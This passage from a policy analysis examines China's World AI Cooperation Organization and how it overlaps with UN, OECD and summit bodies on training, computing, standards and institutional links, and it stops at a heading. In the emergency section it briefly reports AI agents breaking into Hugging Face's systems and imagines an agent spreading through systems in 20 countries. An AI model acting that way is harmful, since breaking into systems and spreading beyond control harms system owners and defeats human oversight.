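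WAICO's matching platform would work much like the service Guterres proposed for gifts in kind. SESEC expects the platform to support "AI+" projects, which add AI to existing industries, and to encourage shared open-source software. Under the UN plan, companies could provide services at cost or below market rates in return for access to new markets and skilled workers. Suppliers would therefore have a commercial interest in both the UN service and WAICO's platform, so a government would need to know who had checked that an offer suited its needs. The UN plan says help should come at the recipient's request and fit its national AI strategy. WAICO's Council has not yet written comparable rules.

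### Institutions that already work with both sides

UNIDO has supported Shanghai's World AI Conference since 2018. At the 2024 conference it opened an AI centre in the city with backing from China's industry ministry and the Shanghai government, according to UNIDO's *WAIC*. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which hosts the centre, works with Huawei, Alibaba and SenseTime and has developed more than 50 AI standards for China, according to its profile on a UNIDO website. The institute's director, Haitao Song, also sits on the UN Panel.

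Officials from countries including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Zambia attended a workshop there in October 2025 to learn about AI. Song also invited them to take part in the planned WAICO, and Chinese companies presented their products, according to Bi (2025), in *AI for all*. All four countries later signed the WAICO agreement, although nothing suggests that the workshop persuaded them. Seeing working products is useful for officials, but they should also hear from people who have no product to sell.

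Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance was a founding member of the UN-supported network. On 17 July 2026, the day after the WAICO signing, it co-organised a forum in Shanghai with Alibaba's cloud business. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, joined a session there on the network, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026). Xinhua's *China Attends Launch of Global AI Capacity Development Network* (2026) reports that China's government has also promised to help the network find more partners.

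Eight of the 14 countries that had nominated centres for the network by February 2026 have since signed the WAICO agreement. Their centres could therefore pass information between the UN and WAICO, but none has the authority to decide which organisation should do what.

### What the OECD and the New Delhi summit add

The OECD mainly offers advice. Non-member governments can use its AI Policy Toolkit, definitions and policy database, but none of these provides computing time.

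The New Delhi summit publicised the UN network five months before its launch. Indian officials said at the session that they would expand the AI courses in India's training programme for foreign officials, which began in 1964. The declaration's charter on access to AI resources was voluntary, so a country that wanted help after the summit still had to ask India, another government or a UN agency.

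### Who writes technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed way of making, describing or testing something. Standards let a hospital in one country compare its AI supplier's claims with those of a supplier elsewhere, because both use the same terms and methods. Three international bodies write many of them:

- **ISO**, the International Organization for Standardization, covers most industries. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country.
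- **IEC**, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic technology and also works through national committees.
- **The ITU** covers telecommunications. Governments are its members, and companies and universities can join its technical work.

ISO and IEC have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its standards include a common vocabulary, guidance on risk and ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Experts draft each standard, and national bodies vote on it. To pass, a draft normally needs two-thirds of the votes of the countries taking part in the committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it.

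These standards are voluntary, but they can become hard to avoid because governments cite them in laws and buyers require them in contracts. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are also generally expected to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Those who influence a standard can therefore influence markets in many countries.

Poorer countries can vote but often lack the specialists to take part in years of drafting. Training could help with that, whoever provides it.

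### Whether WAICO could issue its own standards

Chinese officials have described WAICO's role in standards in different ways. In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. A year later, standards were not among the three work priorities that SESEC listed. The founding agreement takes a middle position, with a clause on coordinating standards that also covers interoperability and the sharing of best practices, as Magliveras notes.

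WAICO could probably issue its own voluntary standards, since Magliveras describes nothing in the agreement that would stop the Council from adopting them. Binding standards would be much harder to justify under a clause about coordination.

Drafting standards would also take time, because WAICO has no technical committees. Other governments might not accept its texts as international standards for trade purposes. World Trade Organization members agreed in 2000 that such standards should come from an open process that seeks consensus. WAICO could point out that any state may join and that its Council seeks consensus first, but the Council can also decide by a two-thirds vote.

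Promoting existing standards would be quicker. WAICO could translate them, train people to use them and help members send experts to ISO, IEC and ITU meetings. Members might also agree on a position before ITU votes, as some analysts expect them to do at the UN.

The matching platform could affect standards even if the Council never adopts any. Someone will have to decide what information suppliers must provide and which tests their products must pass. Requirements based on Chinese practice would make it easier for companies that already meet Chinese standards to qualify, while requirements based on ISO and IEC standards could help those standards spread.

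### The worry about dependence on Chinese systems

SESEC raises the worry that members will end up with Chinese standards. One reason for this worry is the cost of changing supplier. Once staff have learned one company's tools and a ministry has stored its data to suit them, switching means paying for new systems and training.

Kenya's vocational colleges show how this can happen with ordinary equipment. Most of them have Chinese-supplied machines, and China trains Kenyan technicians to operate them, Education Secretary Julius Migos Ogamba said in Xinhua's *Cooperation with China helps Kenya advance vocational training* (2026). He credited the programme with producing more skilled graduates and said he hopes a fourth phase will standardise the equipment. Standardisation would simplify teaching and repairs but make changing supplier more expensive. Ogamba also warned that AI could quickly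 make some equipment obsolete, and that replacing it could be costly.

WAICO's supporters answer that open models reduce dependence. A government can download such a model, adapt it to local languages and run it on computers of its choice, and the developer cannot switch off that copy. A Chinese research institute contrasts this approach with American export controls and exclusive alliances, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*. Guterres's financing plan also favours open models because poorer countries can adapt them without paying to build their own.

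A downloadable model largely meets a country's need for the model itself, but the country still needs chips, electricity and people who can maintain the system. It may also want newer versions, and China has considered limiting foreign access to some of its leading models. A government that can download a model but lacks the computers to run it will still depend on a foreign cloud company.

Governments can also reduce the risk by using several suppliers. Dependence on American companies raises the same problem, and some UN-linked programmes could increase that dependence. The Saudi course for women, for example, ends with a Microsoft certificate. Where WAICO gives members a Chinese alternative to American services, it could improve their bargaining position, provided they can move their data and models between the two.

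### What a Kenyan ministry could get today

Suppose a Kenyan ministry wants a chatbot that answers questions about public benefits in Swahili and English. The ministry would need trained staff, computing time to adapt a model, and a way to test whether the answers are right. Kenya is better connected than most countries because it signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, has a centre in the UN network, and was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes.

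#### Training

Training is easier to find than computing power or technical standards. UNESCO and the Kenya School of Government offer officials an online course on AI and digital government, developed with Oxford University. They aim to reach 20,000 people by 2027, according to the Joint SDG Fund's *Global Training in Kenya Strengthens Public Sector Leadership for AI* (2026). UNESCO and the ITU also held a four-day, EU-funded course in Nairobi in May 2026, but it had only 30 places for people from 20 countries. The Saudi programme has trained more than 300 women in Kenya's foreign ministry.

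The ministry could also approach JKUAT, a public university near Nairobi whose AI centre represents Kenya in the UN-supported network. The centre opened in December 2025 and plans to offer courses, do research and help with policy.

The ministry could ask China for some of the 5,000 places. Chinese organisations also train people in Kenya. In November 2026 China's broadcasting regulator held a two-day workshop in Nairobi on using AI to make programmes and advertisements. Kenya's state broadcaster is to receive 40 free AI accounts, technical help with its archives and 100 hours of Chinese programming, according to Xinhua's *China launches AI media training in Kenya to boost digital cooperation* (2026). The accounts are useful, but the package also promotes Chinese media.

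#### Computing time

UNDP's AI Hub made the most specific offer. In February 2026 it announced 1.5 million hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, for 130 African innovators, according to the Embassy of Italy in Kenya's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). Divided equally, that is about 11,500 hours each, enough to run 16 chips for a month. A small team could adapt an existing model in that time but could not train a leading one from scratch.

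The ministry could not have applied directly, because the offer was for start-ups and other private companies. The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 120 African startups keys to AI revolution* (2026) reports that the offer ran only from November 2025 to April 2026 and gives a slightly lower figure of 120 ventures, chosen from more than 300 applicants. The ministry could hire a company that had received computing time, or ask JKUAT's centre whether another member of the UN network would share some. The network lists shared computing as an area of cooperation but has not announced any amounts.

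#### Testing

None of the organisations offers a complete test for this kind of chatbot. The network of AI safety institutes comes closest, since its joint tests have included Swahili, but it can help Kenya only with methods. An auditor could certify under ISO/IEC 42001 that the ministry manages AI in an orderly way, but this would not show that its chatbot gives correct answers.

Fudan's centre released an improved AI tool for ethics reviews in July 2026, but it focuses on medicine and would not fill the gap either. The ministry will probably have to write its own test using real questions about benefits and ask Swahili speakers who know the rules to mark the answers.

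| Source of help | Training | Computing time | Testing | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN agencies | Online course and occasional workshops | Recent offer for private companies only | Guidance | Donors pay for much of it, so places and time are limited |
| UN-supported network | Planned courses at JKUAT | Possible, with no amounts announced | Advice on ethics and policy | Members choose what to give |
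| China | Share of 5,000 places, plus workshops in Kenya | AI accounts for the state broadcaster | Ethics-review tool at Fudan | May come with Chinese products or media |
| WAICO | None yet | None yet | None yet | Kenya has signed but does not appear to have ratified |
| OECD | Online policy guide | None | Definitions and data on AI incidents | Open to non-members |
| AI summits | Indian courses promoted in New Delhi | Voluntary charter only | Methods from the network of AI safety institutes | Kenya belongs to the network |

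#### Where the offers duplicate or conflict

The clearest duplication is in introductory training. UNESCO, the ITU, JKUAT, Saudi Arabia, India and China all offer or plan courses, but nobody offers the ministry guaranteed computing time. According to TechAfrica News (2026), Kenya's government also held early talks with Germany about a second national AI centre, which would develop skills and data much as JKUAT's does. The two centres could specialise, but they would also compete for the same small group of experts.

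Conflicts are more likely once the ministry chooses a system. Staff might learn to use Chinese tools in one course and Microsoft's in another, then find that the available computing time is on a server in Italy. If the chatbot uses personal records, Kenya's data protection law sets conditions for sending them abroad, whichever country offers to help.

The ministry can use different partners for different needs. It could train its staff through UNESCO, adapt an open Chinese model and run it on computers in Kenya or Europe. To keep that freedom, it should insist in every agreement on the right to take its data and adapted model to another supplier. A Kenyan delegate could also propose such a rule for WAICO's matching platform, but Kenya could vote on it only after ratifying the WAICO agreement and becoming a member.

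## Which governments belong to which bodies, and whether the overlap does harm

Kenya is unusually well connected for a WAICO founder. SESEC names 37 of the 38 founders. All 37 belong to the UN, but only six have a formal link to the OECD's AI work or endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The counts below leave out the 38th founder, which joined by the end of August 2026, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a newsletter that the internet scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter writes for DENIC, Germany's domain registry.

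| List | WAICO founders on it | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| OECD members | 0 of 37 | None |
| Candidates for OECD membership | 2 | Brazil, Indonesia |
| GPAI members | 3 | Brazil, Senegal, Serbia |
| OECD AI Principles | 3 | Brazil directly; Senegal and Serbia as GPAI members |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 4 | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Kenya |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | At least 8 | China, Indonesia, Iran, Myanmar, Oman, Russia, Senegal, Tanzania |

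The New Delhi figure of eight is a minimum, because other founders may also have endorsed the text. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) names six of the eight, and Odisha Bytes' *India Calls For ‘AI For All’* (2026) adds China and Russia. The published totals differ because some governments signed late. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

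No OECD member has signed the WAICO agreement. The OECD ended membership talks with Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Still, five WAICO founders (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) have, as G20 members, accepted AI principles drawn from the OECD text.

### Governments with ties to both sides

Five founders besides China have links that could let them carry information between WAICO and the older bodies.

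**Brazil** has the most overlapping ties. It is a candidate for OECD membership, a GPAI member and a WAICO founder, so Brazilian officials could see drafts at the OECD in Paris and at WAICO in Shanghai before either organisation adopts them.

**Indonesia** has fewer links, but one person handles two of them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded that Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, signed the WAICO agreement. He also leads Indonesia's team for joining the OECD. OECD committees compare a candidate's laws with the organisation's standards, so Indonesian officials will have to study the AI Principles closely, whether or not they raise them at WAICO.

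**Serbia** hosted GPAI's ministers in Belgrade in December 2024. It is also a candidate for EU membership and must bring its law into line with the AI Act before it can join. It therefore has a reason to object early to any WAICO standard that conflicts with the Act.

**Senegal** could tell the other 12 African founders, none of them in GPAI, what GPAI is planning, and tell GPAI what those governments need.

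**Kenya** is in neither GPAI nor the OECD, but it belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, which gives it access to testing methods that WAICO does not plan to develop.

These governments could usefully share drafts, work plans and early warnings that two bodies are about to start the same project. Passing on published reports would add little, because anyone can read them. But a delegate often cannot share a draft that other members regard as confidential, and members who suspect that their papers are going to Beijing or Washington may stop circulating them. Many governments also assign the organisations to different ministries, which don't always talk to each other.

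Their formal power is also greater in GPAI than in WAICO. GPAI decides by consensus, so Brazil, Senegal or Serbia could each block a decision. In a WAICO Council of 38, all five together would be eight votes short of a blocking minority. They are therefore better placed to stop GPAI from interfering with WAICO's work than to stop WAICO from interfering with GPAI's.

There is no public evidence that any of the five has acted as a go-between. WAICO has no Council yet, so they have had little to relay. The American draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" could also make the role harder to take on. To join the OECD, Indonesia and Brazil need the consent of every member, including the United States, which could raise WAICO during the talks.

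### What the count of 118 countries measured

In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted how many countries took part in seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles
- the G20 AI principles
- GPAI's ministerial declaration of 2022
- a G7 ministers' statement of 2023
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention
- the Bletchley Declaration
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement

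It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of them, while seven were party to all.

The seven countries in all seven initiatives are the members of the G7. No other country could have been in all of them, because one was a G7 statement, so the figure of seven is less striking than it looks. The figure of 118 countries in none of the initiatives is more informative, since being in any one of seven quite different groups would have kept a country out of that count.

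SESEC names 37 founders of WAICO, and 28 of them were among the 118 countries that were party to none of the seven initiatives. The other nine are Brazil, China, Georgia, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia, Senegal, Serbia and South Africa. If WAICO were counted as an eighth initiative, and its signatories as parties, at most 90 countries would be party to none. No country would be party to all eight, because no G7 government has signed the WAICO agreement.

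Some of the 28 could take part in international AI governance before WAICO. Iran, Myanmar, Oman and Tanzania had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration and could attend the Global Dialogue, which opened ten days before the WAICO signing. WAICO adds a vote in a permanent organisation, which neither a summit nor the Dialogue offers.

*From Shanghai to the World* (2026), by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, presents WAICO as a way to strengthen the "representation and voice" of the Global South. Ethiopia, one of the 28, gave a more general reason for joining. According to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), its technology ministry cited a "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation" but named no rule or decision it hoped to influence. A count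 of memberships cannot show whether a government has any influence after joining.

### The argument that overlapping institutions do harm

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for several organisations that work on one subject with none of them in charge. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) and defined it as a set of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions".

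Their case was seeds and other plant material. The UN's food agency had treated crop varieties as a common heritage that anyone could use. A 1992 convention on biodiversity then recognised each state's sovereignty over its own genetic resources, while World Trade Organization rules required members to protect the rights of people who bred new varieties. Governments had agreed to these rules in different bodies, often through different ministries, and then had to reconcile them.

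International AI governance also meets the definition. None of the four bodies can give the others instructions, and their subjects overlap. The argument that this does harm has four premises:

1. A government that can choose among several forums will take each issue to the one that suits it.
2. Every additional forum costs time and money, which small governments can least afford.
3. Separate bodies will write rules that diverge.
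4. In an emergency, no body will be clearly responsible.

Critics of overlap conclude that a single body, or at least far fewer bodies, would govern AI better. Even if all four premises are true, this does not follow, because a single body might avoid these problems but create worse ones.

#### Choosing the forum that suits

Governments have done this before, with large effects. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries were dissatisfied with patent talks at the UN's intellectual property agency and moved the subject to trade negotiations. The resulting 1994 agreement made strong intellectual property rules a condition of joining the World Trade Organization, so developing countries that wanted access to export markets had to accept them.

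Governments are already selective about which AI bodies and agreements they join. The United States rejects the Global Dialogue but remains in GPAI and the network of AI safety institutes. China did not sign the Seoul texts and later founded its own organisation, WAICO. When Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, he complained that global AI governance was "still fragmented", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Digital Cooperation Organization Adopts Riyadh AI Declaration*. WAICO could reduce fragmentation if most countries joined it, but the United States, the EU's members, Japan and India have not, so it has so far only added another body.

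It is harder to find a case in which a government escaped an AI rule by changing forums. Most international texts on AI are voluntary, so a government that dislikes one can ignore it. The harm would be serious if governments moved to a weaker forum to avoid a binding obligation, but that is a prediction about rules that do not exist yet.

Defenders of having several bodies say it lets governments keep working in one forum when another is deadlocked. If all international work on AI had depended on the General Assembly, American opposition could have held up much more of it. The network of institutes lets American officials develop tests with foreign colleagues while their government rejects global governance. But China is outside that network and the United States is outside WAICO, so neither body provides a way around deadlock on work that needs both countries.

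#### Stretching small delegations

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp apply the theory to AI in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), arguing that a single body would make participation cheaper because governments would need to follow only one set of meetings. Daniel Drezner had argued more generally in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009) that complicated sets of rules favour powerful states, which can pay for the lawyers and diplomats needed to navigate them.

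The calendar had become crowded by July 2026. That month included the UN Panel's report, the Global Dialogue and the WAICO signing. According to DENIC, the ITU also announced an "AI for Good Global Commission" that month, a UN forum on the information society met in Geneva, and a new UN body on cybersecurity held its first meeting in New York.

Egriselda López of El Salvador, a country of about six million people, chaired the cybersecurity meeting two weeks after co-chairing the Global Dialogue. López's two posts show that a diplomat from a small country can hold an influential position, and that a few people do much of the work. Having the same person in both posts may also help coordination, since López knows what governments said at both meetings.

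Small governments also face many smaller initiatives. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists, among others, an AI forum of the Organisation of Turkic States, a human-rights declaration by the South American trade bloc Mercosur and a forum that China held with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

The UN has itself added another body, the new ITU commission. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, chair it. Its members include the heads of UNESCO and the World Trade Organization and senior people from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese company ZTE. Kleinwächter notes that civil society has no representatives on the commission and that the commission's relationship to the UN Panel is unclear.

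The number of meetings and the duplication of training courses and scientific reports are documented, but the effect on small governments is partly inferred. At least 30 UN members sent no delegation to Geneva, but nobody has established whether they lacked staff, money or interest. A useful study would follow a few small foreign ministries for a year and record which AI meetings they missed and why.

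Organisers can make attendance easier by holding meetings together, as they did in Geneva, where DENIC reports 12,000 participants from 177 countries in one week of digital events. A small government can also pick one or two bodies and ignore the rest, which works best when the others make no decisions that affect it. If a WAICO founder stays away from the Council, for example, two-thirds of those present could settle the membership fees without it.

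#### Writing rules that diverge

The evidence for AI so far shows more convergence than critics of overlap might expect. The EU and the Council of Europe both adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, although no organisation could require them to. This fits another of Raustiala and Victor's arguments, that governments belonging to several bodies have a reason to make the rules consistent because they have to live with all of them.

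The two scientific reports define "loss of control" differently, which is a small sign of divergence. So far this mostly makes the reports harder to compare. It would matter more if a law used the term to decide when a company must report an incident or shut down a system.

WAICO has issued no standards, so conflict with those of other bodies is still a prediction. Magliveras speculates that if WAICO adopted binding rules, the UN would have good reason to bring it into the Global Dialogue as an organisation, alongside its individual members, and could hardly ignore its work when drafting a future text on AI. On this view, the first body to write detailed rules gains an advantage, even if its membership is fairly small. The OECD's experience supports this, but its definition of AI spread partly because the EU, which has a very large market, wanted a compatible text. WAICO would similarly need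 China or several other large members to put its rules into national law.

Robert Keohane and David Victor argue in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that a loose set of institutions can adapt more easily than a single comprehensive one when governments have different interests and are unsure what will work. A small group of governments can try something, and others can copy it if it succeeds.

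For example, the OECD was able to simplify the G7's reporting framework for AI companies after little more than a year because it didn't have to persuade 193 governments first. But other governments learn from an experiment only if somebody compares the results. No organisation is responsible for comparing what the OECD, the UN, the summit hosts and WAICO have tried on AI, so governments may learn little from much of this variety.

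#### Acting in an emergency

In other fields, international rules assign responsibility clearly. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government that finds a possible international health emergency must notify the organisation within 24 hours of assessing it. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments agreed on a convention that requires them to notify other countries, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, of nuclear accidents that could affect those countries.

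AI has no equivalent. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, none of the four bodies had a duty to warn other governments. The UN Panel reviewed the evidence afterwards, but it has no power to investigate a company or order a response.

There is therefore no responsible body. The prediction that this will make a future emergency worse is reasonable, because if an AI agent were spreading through computer systems in 20 countries, officials would have to work out whom to call while it spread.

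In July 2026, 1,384 employees of AI companies in the United States signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to DENIC. They warned that AI development could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, a task that none of the four bodies has.

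The usual defence of overlap, that organisations can back one another up, is weakest here. Backups work only if each organisation knows when to step in. Otherwise, each can assume that another is handling the problem. A single body does not guarantee a prompt response either, as many governments were slow to act after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. Governments could agree on a duty to report serious AI incidents to one office without putting that office in charge of the rest of AI policy.

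### Whether a single body would do better

Supporters of a single organisation argue that companies can offer an AI system in most of the world at once, so a country with strict rules cannot fully protect itself from a developer in a country with none. Magliveras concludes that regulation has to be global and that the UN should have provided it. He thinks newcomers such as WAICO are trying to take over this role because the UN failed to fill it.

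Völkerrechtsblog compares four ways to organise an international AI body and prefers one run by governments, with experts and civil society taking part. Its tasks would include helping countries obtain technology and keeping AI capabilities from becoming too concentrated.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues make a narrower proposal, for an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, as meeting agreed standards. Each country would regulate its own developers, and members could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Governments would have a strong reason to comply, because losing certification could mean losing export markets. But the main markets would have to agree to shut each other out for failing to meet the standards, which is hard to imagine while the United States and China are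 building separate groups of partners.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp set out two main dangers of centralisation. The first is that a central body can be slow to create and hard to change, which matters because AI moves so fast. The second is that the more a treaty requires of countries, the fewer may join, so one that nearly every country can accept may require very little.

AI governance offers some support for the second point. WAICO's founders have very different political systems, but their duties are light. The New Delhi Declaration won far more support than the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but it calls for less. The trade-off is not strict, however, because governments can accept strong language fairly easily when it does not bind them, as the varied group behind the Bletchley Declaration did.

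The 2020 paper concludes that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be better than many separate ones, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation because governments would be stuck with it. It says fragmentation is likely to persist and recommends that researchers watch whether the institutions organise themselves. The UN Panel, the Global Dialogue, the AI summits and WAICO were all created after it was published.

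Later authors have mostly looked for ways to improve the existing system. Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine and colleagues argue in *Global AI governance* (2024) that rivalry between states and the weaknesses of international institutions make it hard to create a powerful new body. They recommend strengthening existing institutions and the coordination between them. The UN's Advisory Body came to a similar view that year. It did not recommend an international AI agency, but it thought governments might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor and enforce, if the risks became more serious.

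This is the more convincing position for now, mainly because a single body is not currently an option. The American government rejects global governance of AI, and China would be unlikely to submit to an organisation it saw as American-led. A central body that included neither country would leave out the developers of most of the leading models. The argument is weaker as a long-term defence of overlap. If governments one day agreed that some AI systems were too dangerous to develop without inspection, the inspectors would need common rules and a clear chain of command.

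Keohane and Victor propose six criteria for judging a regime complex without comparing it to an ideal organisation: coherence, accountability, determinacy (whether the rules are clear enough to follow), sustainability, epistemic quality (whether the rules rest on good knowledge) and fairness.

The AI bodies do best on knowledge, providing two international expert reports and the OECD's data. Fairness has improved since 2024, because many countries that were party to none of the seven initiatives can now speak at the Global Dialogue or, once they ratify, vote in WAICO. Coherence is mixed, because a definition of AI is widely shared but the bodies have not agreed how to divide the work. Sustainability is doubtful while the Dialogue's future is undecided and the summits need a new host each time.

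The four bodies do worst on determinacy and accountability. Most of their texts are too general to tell whether a government has followed them, and almost nobody has the job of checking. Merging the bodies would not fix this unless governments also accepted clearer duties, which they could already do in any of the four.

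## How WAICO could be linked to the UN, the OECD and the summits

Governments could link the four bodies without merging them. As of early December 2026, WAICO had no publicly known formal agreement with the UN, the OECD or a summit host. Contact so far has consisted of speeches and visits, such as Guterres's attendance at the signing. WAICO cannot sign anything yet because it will not legally exist until two more states ratify its founding agreement.

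On 31 July, Fu Cong told diplomats in New York that China "stands ready to strengthen policy coordination, institutional cooperation and practical collaboration" with the UN, China Daily reported. Earlier that month, Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news service, relayed a state television report that WAICO's members would explore cooperation with the UN and other international organisations. Neither article mentions a planned agreement or a date.

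WAICO could have five kinds of link with the UN, which the table lists from loosest to closest.

| Link | Who decides | Who could stop it | What WAICO would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending the Global Dialogue | The Dialogue's organisers | The organisers | A chance to speak at a meeting that makes no decisions |
| Memorandum with a UN agency | The heads of both secretariats, sometimes with a committee of governments | Either head, or the committee | Joint courses, shared data and staff contacts |
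| Observer status at the General Assembly | The Assembly, on its legal committee's advice | No single state by right, but a few can cause long delays | A seat without a vote, and entry to the Dialogue |
| Relationship agreement | The Assembly and WAICO's Council | A majority of the Assembly, or just over a third of the Council | Regular exchanges and attendance at each other's meetings |
| Specialised-agency status | The UN's Economic and Social Council, the Assembly and WAICO's Council | A majority in either UN body, or just over a third of WAICO's Council | A permanent place in the UN system, with UN advice on its work and budget |

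### What the WAICO agreement allows

WAICO could initiate a link itself. SESEC notes that WAICO's Council may admit intergovernmental organisations as observers, which would include the UN, the ITU, UNESCO and the OECD.

At its first meeting, the Council could offer these organisations observer status, and each would decide under its own rules whether to accept. An ITU observer could then learn early if WAICO members were planning a course or technical guideline that the ITU already offered. However, the rules of procedure could close some sessions to observers.

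Whether the Council admits UN agencies would be an easy test of China's statement that WAICO supports the UN. The agencies could plan around WAICO's programme if the Council admitted them early and gave them its working papers. Without that access, UN officials would have to rely on what individual members told them.

### A place at the Global Dialogue

WAICO lacks the General Assembly observer status that independent organisations needed for the first Global Dialogue, and is unlikely to get it before the second meeting, in May 2027.

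Governments choose their own delegates, so a WAICO member could get around this by bringing someone from the Secretariat. The Co-Chairs could also set aside time for other AI initiatives, as the organisers did in Geneva. According to DENIC, participants there criticised the number of separate forums and called for a "dialogue of dialogues". Another such session would need only the organisers' agreement, not a new resolution.

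Attendance would let other governments question WAICO's staff in public about its plans. The talks on common understandings are for governments, so WAICO itself would have no part in them, though its members will be there as individual governments.

The OECD's experience suggests modest expectations, since it already has observer status and the Co-Chairs' conclusions still do not mention it.

### Memoranda and working contacts

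A memorandum of understanding is a written plan for cooperation between two organisations, usually without legal force. Their staff draft it, their lawyers check it and their heads sign it. Some UN agencies must also consult their member governments. For example, the head of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, prepared a memorandum on joint activities with ECOWAS, a group of West African states, then submitted it to a committee of member governments. In such agencies, governments that distrust WAICO could delay even a plan for joint training.

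An organisation can also become an observer at a single UN agency. In 2026 the Digital Cooperation Organization, which is working with Bahrain on the study for a global AI treaty initiative, asked to attend WIPO's assemblies as an observer. WIPO also invites its observers to committees that deal with their subject, according to a WIPO document of June 2026. WAICO could make similar requests to agencies that work on AI.

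#### The mediation organisation in Hong Kong

The best guide to WAICO's early contacts is the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), another treaty body that China initiated. IOMed helps states and investors settle disputes. Thirty-three countries signed its convention in Hong Kong on 30 May 2025. IOMed started work three months later, after China, Nicaragua and Venezuela had ratified the convention, according to a Polish research institute's bulletin, *China Launches the International Organisation for Mediation* (Kolarz and Przychodniak, 2025).

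WAICO has moved more slowly. Nicaragua and Venezuela have signed its agreement too, but more than four months after the ceremony neither appears to have ratified it.

IOMed first approached the UN at staff level. In October 2025 its deputy head, Sun Jin, visited the mediation staff of the UN's political affairs department to explore cooperation, according to IOMed (2025). That month, a representative of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, acknowledged the new organisation at an event IOMed held with China's UN mission.

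IOMed (2026) reported that by January 2026 it was an observer in UNCITRAL's working group on investment dispute reform, where Sun spoke about procedural reforms. It attended another of the group's meetings in Vietnam in September. UNCITRAL's secretary, Anna Joubin-Bret, is due to speak at IOMed's first forum on 8 December 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Leaders to Explore How Mediation Can Advance Peace and Prosperity at* (2026).

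IOMed could therefore take part in a relevant UN working group less than five months after it began work. It does not appear to have asked for observer status at the General Assembly. WAICO could likewise benefit more from a seat in a technical group on training or standards than from one in the Assembly.

Such contacts do not show that two organisations complement each other. Kolarz and Przychodniak expect IOMed to work mainly as a parallel mechanism for China to use when existing courts are unlikely to give it a good result. An organisation can attend UN meetings and still compete with other bodies for cases or, as WAICO might, over standards and influence.

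By October 2026, IOMed had 48 signatories but only 18 contracting states, according to China Daily's *Intl mediation platform turns one, shows results* (2026). Similarly, a UN agency that signs a memorandum with WAICO in its first year may be dealing with a much smaller organisation than the list of founders suggests.

#### A counterpart for WAICO's staff

WAICO's staff would most naturally work with the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which already maps the UN's training programmes. The group has more than 50 members from across the UN system, according to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*. WAICO could not join without becoming part of that system, but it could send the group a list of its planned courses. That would need no treaty or vote, and would help WAICO and the UN avoid paying for the same training.

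### Observer status at the General Assembly

In 1994 the General Assembly decided to limit new observers to states and to intergovernmental organisations whose work is of interest to it. WAICO should meet that test, since the Assembly has passed several resolutions on AI. Getting the status takes four steps:

1. A UN member writes to the Secretary-General and asks to put the request on the Assembly's agenda.
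2. The Assembly adopts the agenda.
3. The Sixth Committee, a legal committee in which all UN members sit, debates the request and makes a recommendation.
4. The Assembly decides.

The process normally takes more than half a year. Bhutan sent a request on behalf of a mountain research centre in May 2025, and the committee first discussed it in October, according to the United Nations' *Observer status for the International Centre for Integrated Mountain Development*. If a WAICO member followed the same timetable in 2027, the Assembly could decide near the end of that year. By then the Assembly may also have decided whether to continue the Global Dialogue, so WAICO could qualify to attend only after the Dialogue has ended.

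No state has a veto, but the committee usually works by consensus, so a few objections can hold up a request for years. The United Nations reported that the committee put off five requests in 2019, including one from the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc. In November 2025 the committee recommended a year's delay for a food security organisation that Kazakhstan had proposed, according to the United Nations' *Observer status for the Islamic Organization for Food Security*. That request then returned to the provisional agenda for the next session.

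WAICO's supporters could force a vote and would probably win, because few governments joined the United States in voting against the UN Panel. But a contested vote would make WAICO look like one side's project, which many of its members want to avoid.

#### What it did for the bank and the Shanghai group

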